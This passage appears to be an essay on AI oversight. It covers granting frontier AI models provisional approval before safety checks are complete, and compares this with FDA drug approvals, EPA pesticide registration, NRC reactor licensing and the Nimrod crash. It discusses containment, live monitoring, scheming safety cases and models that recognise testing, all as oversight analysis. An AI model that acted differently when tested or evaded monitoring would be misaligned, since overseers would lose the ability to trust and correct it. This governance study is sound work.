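| A party to finish the checks | Access for auditors, and four outside assessors | Which work stops if they miss their deadline? |

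The riskiest step is probably the move from research to internal use. During research, the safety case can rest largely on containment. According to IT之家, once staff use a model, they can give it access to more of the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems, and OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring. If this raised the share of the loss within the model's reach from 10% to 50%, the 2.5% threshold in the earlier example would fall to about 0.5%. The panel would then need stronger evidence, but the model would no longer be in the conditions where the company had collected most of its evidence.

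OpenAI says that decisions about moving between stages "may" go to its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee, so someone has to decide which ones do. Any move that gives a model much wider access should go to the board committee, because the people who run the project have an interest in calling it routine.

OpenAI has already restricted its own work in this way. In August, it held its largest planned training run while it tried smaller ones, and it assessed paused jobs individually before resuming them, according to Help Net Security. That is better evidence of its intentions than a set of guidelines. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted whether the September guidelines would be enough, but thought OpenAI would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if it fully implemented them. 卜 reports that OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines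 in September and expected to keep changing them. An overseer should therefore judge each run by the rules the company actually followed.

### When people come to depend on the system

A provisional approval can become permanent because people rearrange their work around the system. Suppose hospitals use the assistant to maintain their software for two years and dismiss the contractors who used to do it. Suspending the assistant until a conclusive check is complete might now cost 500, compared with 5 for delaying its release. The threshold for leaving it in full use rises from 0.05% to about 4.8%. A system with a p of 3% would have failed on the first day but would pass two years later, even though nobody had learned anything new about its safety.

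The overseer can't ignore the greater harm from withdrawing the assistant, because patients could suffer if it disappeared overnight. But the approval created that risk and the overseer could have foreseen it, so the first decision should allow for it. If there is a 10% chance that the pilot will turn into unrestricted use that nobody can end, h rises from 1% to about 11%. The threshold for starting the pilot then falls from 2.4% to about 0.25%, even counting the extra benefit.

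A developer gains from becoming hard to remove, so the overseer should limit dependence on the system while the approval is provisional. It could forbid uses that have no fallback, such as sole control of a hospital's network, and require customers to keep another way of doing the work. The developer could set aside money to help them switch. If the missing evidence hasn't arrived when the approval expires, access could shrink in steps, which would be easier for customers than a sudden end and easier for the overseer to enforce. A confirmed dangerous failure would still call for an immediate stop.

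Overseers and developers can also become dependent on the model under review. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. If the model under review also protects the company's systems, withdrawing it would weaken the protection that the safety case relies on. The company should keep a second defence that works without that model, and should switch to it for a day every few months while the model is still available as a fallback.

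## How has approval before full verification worked in other industries?

AI overseers have barely begun to grant approvals that depend on later evidence, but other regulators have done so for decades. In the United States, companies can sell some medicines and pesticides before they finish studying them, and public records show how often companies submitted the missing studies and what regulators did when a company didn't. Nuclear regulators are much stricter about unfinished checks, while Britain's Ministry of Defence was once so lax about them that it missed a fault that killed 14 people.

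### Cancer drugs and surrogate measures

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually approves a drug only after trials show that it helps patients, for example by lengthening their lives. Since 1992 it has also offered accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious illnesses and promise more than existing treatments. Companies can seek this approval using a surrogate measure, which doctors can observe sooner than the benefit itself. For a cancer drug, this might be whether a tumour shrinks or how long it stays stable, according to HealthDay (2024). The surrogate only has to be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run confirmatory trials to find out whether patients do benefit, usually while doctors are already prescribing the drug.

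Surrogates save time but can mislead. For example, a drug may shrink a tumour without helping the patient live longer. The coding assistant's practice networks are also a kind of surrogate. Testers can quickly see whether the assistant breaks into them, but the panel wants to know whether it would break into real ones.

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, checked how often the predicted benefit appeared. According to Oncology Nursing News' *Less Than Half of Recently Approved Cancer Drugs Show a Clinical Benefit*, the FDA gave accelerated approval to 129 cancer drugs between 2013 and 2023, and 46 of them had more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials had not shown a clinical benefit for 26 of those 46 (57%).

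Healio's *‘Substantial uncertainty’ about clinical value of most accelerated approval cancer drugs* (2024) notes that seven of the 26 drugs were still in confirmatory trials, with no efficacy results yet. If all seven trials succeed, the share of drugs with a confirmed benefit will rise from 43% to 59%.

The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, so at least nine drugs received it without a trial that showed the kind of benefit the researchers were looking for. The FDA may have had other evidence for these drugs, such as better results on another surrogate. An AI overseer could similarly rely on another surrogate if it renewed the assistant's approval because the assistant had failed to break into a new set of practice networks.

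Early approval can still make sense when only about half of the drugs turn out to work. If a drug has a 26 in 46 chance of not working, then by the earlier formula accepting it is better than waiting when early access to a drug that works is worth at least 1.3 times the harm of taking one that doesn't. A patient with no other treatment and little time left could reasonably value early access that highly. But in the illustrative figures for an AI system, the loss from an unsafe release was 2,000 times the loss from delay, so an overseer whose approvals were wrong half the time would be far too lenient.

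#### Late trials

According to *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), the FDA had granted accelerated approval to 278 drug applications by the end of 2021, and 104 of them still had unfinished confirmatory trials. For 35 of the 104, at least one trial had passed its original completion date. Four had trials that were between 5 and nearly 12 years late.

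The inspector general found that 35 accelerated approvals had unfinished trials that were past their deadlines. That is about a third of the approvals with unfinished trials, but only about 13% of all accelerated approvals. The true share is probably higher than 13%, because the count leaves out trials that finished late. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reported incorrectly that more than a third of all accelerated approvals miss their deadlines.

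Companies had little reason to finish the trials quickly. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on the 18 drugs with overdue trials. That averages about $250 million per drug per year, though a few popular drugs may account for much of it. A penalty would have to be very large to outweigh that income, and researchers quoted by HCPLive said that manufacturers "face few consequences for delays".

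Congress responded in December 2022 by letting the FDA require that confirmatory trials be under way before it approves a drug. The law also requires companies to report their progress every six months and gives the agency a quicker procedure for withdrawing approval. Starting trials early may help most, because once any doctor can prescribe a drug, patients have less reason to join a trial that might give them an older treatment instead. An AI overseer could likewise require that outsiders start rerunning the break-in tests before any customer gets access.

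Withdrawals had already sped up before the new law. The inspector general found that companies or the FDA had withdrawn 13% of all accelerated approvals, with half of those withdrawals occurring since January 2021. MedPath's *Study Reveals Most Cancer Drugs with Accelerated FDA Approval Fail* reports that in Liu and colleagues' study, the time before a withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6. However, the time before conversion to regular approval rose from 1.6 years to 3.6.

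The FDA doesn't work for the companies it regulates, but it can go against the advice of its own experts. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* reviewed 24 accelerated approvals and identified concerns with three. The FDA had approved all three despite doubts from its reviewers, its outside advisers or both. For two of them, it had considered analyses that weren't in the company's original plan. Two of the three drugs are now off the market, and the third drug's confirmatory trial is late. Three cases can't show that reviewers are usually right, but they suggest that whoever overrules a reviewer should have to publish a reason.

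### Pesticides and missing studies

Until 1978, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to reject a new pesticide that lacked the latest tests, even if an identical older product was still on sale. Congress created conditional registration that year partly to remove this unfairness, according to EPA's *Conditional Pesticide Registration*. The law lets the agency register the new product and collect the missing data later.

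Conditional registration also covers new uses of existing pesticides, and new active ingredients whose makers haven't had time to complete a recently introduced test. For a new ingredient, the EPA must find that its use won't cause unreasonable risk to the environment while the maker finishes the test. Companies typically get one to four years to finish.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its *Pesticides* (2013) describes an EPA database that listed 69% of some 16,000 pesticides as conditionally registered. The EPA said this figure was wrong. Its staff had used the term for unrelated matters, such as label changes, and the software couldn't change a pesticide's status after the company had supplied its data.

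The agency therefore had no reliable way to tell which companies still owed it studies. Each of its 20 product managers was responsible for about 800 pesticides, and they kept track of them with spreadsheets, handwritten notes and memory.

Some gaps lasted a decade. The EPA conditionally registered the weedkiller foramsulfuron in November 2002 and wanted two studies of its effects on plants by December 2004. In 2012 it discovered that the company had never sent them. Another company submitted a honeybee study in 2001 for acetamiprid, which belongs to a group of insecticides that beekeepers and others suspect of harming bees. The EPA then registered acetamiprid, and when it reviewed the pesticide again in 2012, it found that it had never assessed the study.

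EPA officials replied that routine work usually reveals missing data and that every conditionally registered pesticide had met the legal safety standard anyway. They had examined 544 registrations and concluded that companies had completed 96% of the required actions on time. GAO couldn't confirm this, partly because the agency couldn't find some documents. The officials may well have been right that most companies met their deadlines, but without better records, the agency couldn't identify the companies that hadn't.

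The officials also couldn't recall ever canceling a registration because of the later data. The early approvals may have been sound, or the agency may not have reviewed the incoming data closely enough.

In 2008 the EPA conditionally registered the insecticide flubendiamide, and its makers agreed to withdraw it if the agency found that it unreasonably harmed the environment. In 2015 the agency concluded that the insecticide could seriously affect aquatic life in as little as two years. According to Agri-Pulse's *EPA judge upholds pesticide registration cancellation* (2016), a judge at the agency upheld the cancellation because the companies had accepted those terms. Farmers had been using the product for years by then, but the agreement spared the EPA an argument over whether it could withdraw the pesticide.

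The record-keeping took much longer to fix. GAO pointed out in 1986 that the EPA had no system for monitoring the missing data, and the EPA answered that it was developing one. GAO did not accept until 2024 that a working system was in place. By then the EPA had stopped using conditional registration for new active ingredients but still used it for new products and new uses.

### Nuclear reactors at Vogtle

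An American combined licence allows a company to build a nuclear plant and, if the finished plant meets certain conditions, to run it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts the design and grants the licence before the reactor is built, when nobody can yet check whether the builders will follow the design. The licence therefore lists inspections, tests and analyses, each with a criterion for passing, and the company can't load fuel until it has met every criterion.

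Unit 3 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia was the first reactor to complete this process, according to NRC (2022). It had to meet 398 listed requirements, according to Southern Company's *Historic Nuclear Regulatory Commission 103(g) finding marks a critical step*, and unit 4 had to meet 364.

The plant's operator, Southern Nuclear, carried out this work and notified the NRC as it completed each item. NRC staff based their finding mainly on these notices and their own inspections of related work, without repeating everything the company had done. An AI overseer might use a similar mixture of developers' reports and spot checks. Unlike such an overseer, the NRC had inspectors stationed at the site and the power to stop the company from loading fuel into the reactor.

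Southern Nuclear finished the list for unit 3 on 29 July 2022, and the NRC authorised fuel loading five days later, on 3 August. For unit 4, NS Energy gives a completion date of 20 July 2023, and the NRC made its finding eight days later. The NRC could decide within days because it had followed the work throughout construction and had agreed beforehand what would count as a pass. AI overseers worried about delaying a launch could do the same.

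Industrial Info Resources described the two new units as years behind schedule and billions of dollars over budget, but we can't tell from this how much of the delay came from the checks. Large construction projects often run late for other reasons, and some of the inspections may have caught faults that would have cost more to repair later.

Meeting 398 criteria still leaves some doubt. If each finding had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about one in three. Many such errors would be harmless, and startup testing might reveal others. This testing follows fuel loading because some measurements require a working reactor. The NRC therefore also lets operation begin before all the evidence is in, but only after the operator has dealt with everything it can check without fuel.

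### The Nimrod safety case

Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto an exposed hot pipe. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate, and he published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009).

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had already drawn up a safety case for the aircraft with a project team from the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took almost four years and ended in March 2005, 18 months before the fire.

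According to Haddon-Cave, the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the one that destroyed Nimrod XV230. The safety case would have scored at best 30|100 on the measure that counts resolved defeaters, which should have prompted questions.

Few people asked any questions, because nearly everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule, 30 years without such a fire give only a 75% chance of ten more. The record was also only partly relevant, because the Nimrod had aged and the Air Force had modified it for refuelling in the air, a change that Haddon-Cave identified as one of the sources of the fire risk.

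The people responsible for checking the safety case shared the assumption. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes how the ministry accepted the contractors' work with little challenge. QinetiQ approved it without checking it carefully. Nobody made sure the work on the open hazards would be finished, and the aircraft kept flying in the meantime.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risks, and that the ministry would then have dealt with them and avoided the loss. He is surely right about the first point, because the fatal hazard was already on the list, but it is less certain that the ministry would have acted in time. Chapter 13 of *The Nimrod Review* describes an organisation under great pressure to cut its output costs by 20% in five years, and grounding or rebuilding old aircraft would have been expensive.

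In a 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave listed other faults in the military's safety cases, including obscure language, too little input from the people who operated the equipment, and audits that checked only whether staff had followed the process. He had recommended renaming them "Risk Cases." A new name might discourage authors from starting with the conclusion, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone reads the list of open hazards.

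### What separates the four cases

| Case | What was unverified when people were first exposed | If the work was late | Who reviewed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer drugs | Whether patients benefit | Sales usually continued | FDA staff, whose agency sometimes approved drugs despite their doubts |
| Pesticides | Some studies of health or environmental effects | The EPA might not notice | EPA staff, with about 800 pesticides per manager |
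| Vogtle reactors | Results that need a fuelled reactor | The reactor stayed empty | NRC staff, including inspectors at the site |
| Nimrod | Most of the listed hazards | The aircraft kept flying | An adviser that approved the case without careful checking |

For Nimrod, "first exposed" means when the ministry accepted the safety case, because crews had already been flying the aircraft for decades.

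Southern Nuclear completed its whole list, while many drug companies were late and the EPA couldn't say how many pesticide makers were. This is most likely because the companies had different amounts to lose by being late. A reactor earns nothing until it has fuel, whereas a drug earns as much as before when its trial is overdue. The National Audit Office (2000), which audits British government spending, similarly reported that taking military equipment into service before acceptance was complete could weaken the ministry's negotiating position, and that pressure from users could lead to concessions. An AI developer whose approval expires unless the evidence arrives is in a position closer to that of the reactor's owner.

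Resources probably mattered too. The NRC was overseeing two new reactors at Vogtle, while a single EPA manager had to track hundreds of products. Automatic cancellation for late data would have given pesticide makers a good reason to submit on time, but only if the agency knew which data were late. An AI overseer should therefore not grant more provisional approvals than its staff can follow up.

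Formal independence helped less than one might expect. QinetiQ was formally independent, but it didn't look closely enough for that to matter. FDA reviewers raised doubts about the three drugs, but they didn't have the final say. An overseer can check for superficial review by asking its outside reviewer to name the most serious hazard still open and explain why it is tolerable, which a reviewer who has only skimmed the case will find difficult.

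These four cases can't show how much each factor contributes, and they aren't a random sample. The Nimrod safety case is well known because an aircraft crashed. Other safety cases may have been prepared just as carelessly for aircraft that never crashed, and we would probably never hear about them. Two reactors with a few years of operation show that a regulator can make a company finish its checks before it starts operating them, but they can't show that the NRC's method prevents accidents.

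### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Accelerated approval mostly postpones proof that a drug works. The company still has to meet the FDA's usual safety standards before it sells the drug, so if a later trial disappoints, it usually means that patients took something useless, perhaps with unpleasant side effects. With the coding assistant, the missing evidence is about whether it can do serious harm. An AI developer that cites accelerated approval as a precedent should have to say whether it wants to postpone evidence that its system works or evidence that it is safe.

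An unproven cancer drug mainly endangers the patients who take it, and they can discuss the risk with their doctors, but users of the assistant could harm people who have never heard of it. Pesticides are a closer match, since flubendiamide threatened creatures in streams rather than the farmers who bought it. A reactor can also hurt people who live nearby, which helps explain why the NRC requires so much evidence before fuel is loaded. If the harm from an AI system could spread as widely, its overseer should follow the NRC's practice more closely than the FDA's.

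AI models also change much faster than drugs or reactors. A drug's molecule stays the same throughout a trial, so the result still applies at the end. The FDA put the median time for cancer trials that confirmed a benefit at 3.1 years, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Panel to Consider Strategies for Timely Completion*. Google DeepMind expected the conclusion of its scheming safety case to hold for successor models for about four months. A three-year confirmatory study of a model would probably finish long after the developer had replaced it. Provisional approval of AI therefore needs checks that take weeks, or checks of things that carry over from one version to the next, such as the monitoring system.

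A developer might prefer the EPA's approach to similar products, which lets a new product rely temporarily on an older one's approval. This makes sense for two pesticides with the same chemistry, but two AI models with the same design may differ in what they can do, because the developer has trained the newer one further, often to give it new abilities. An overseer would need tests of the new model before accepting that the two were similar enough.

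The NRC's method depends on knowing in advance what makes a reactor safe. Engineers could write 398 criteria for Vogtle because they understand how reactors fail and can inspect the parts. Nobody could yet write such a list for a frontier model and be confident that passing every item meant the model was safe. Unlike reactor parts, a model may also recognise when it is being tested. The method would work better for the parts around the model, such as the cutoff switch and the list of permitted connections, because engineers can say what counts as a pass.

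AI overseers also have very little history to learn from. Liu and colleagues could estimate how often surrogates lead to a confirmed benefit because the FDA had approved dozens of drugs based on surrogates, and the researchers could follow them for five years. Even 46 drugs give only a rough guide to future approvals, because the 95% confidence interval for the share without a confirmed benefit runs from about 42% to 70%. An AI overseer that has granted five provisional approvals can learn almost nothing from them about how often it is wrong.

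The EPA now publishes a table of every new active ingredient it has conditionally registered since 2000, with the status of the data each company owed. According to EPA's *Status of Conditional Registrations under FIFRA sec.3(c)(7)(C) from 2000 through 2023*, companies have completed the great majority of these requirements. An AI overseer could at least publish a similar table from its first approval, listing each claim it accepted, the checks it postponed, their due dates and their results. The table would have to include approvals where nothing went wrong, because a list of accidents alone couldn't show how often the overseer's judgement was sound.
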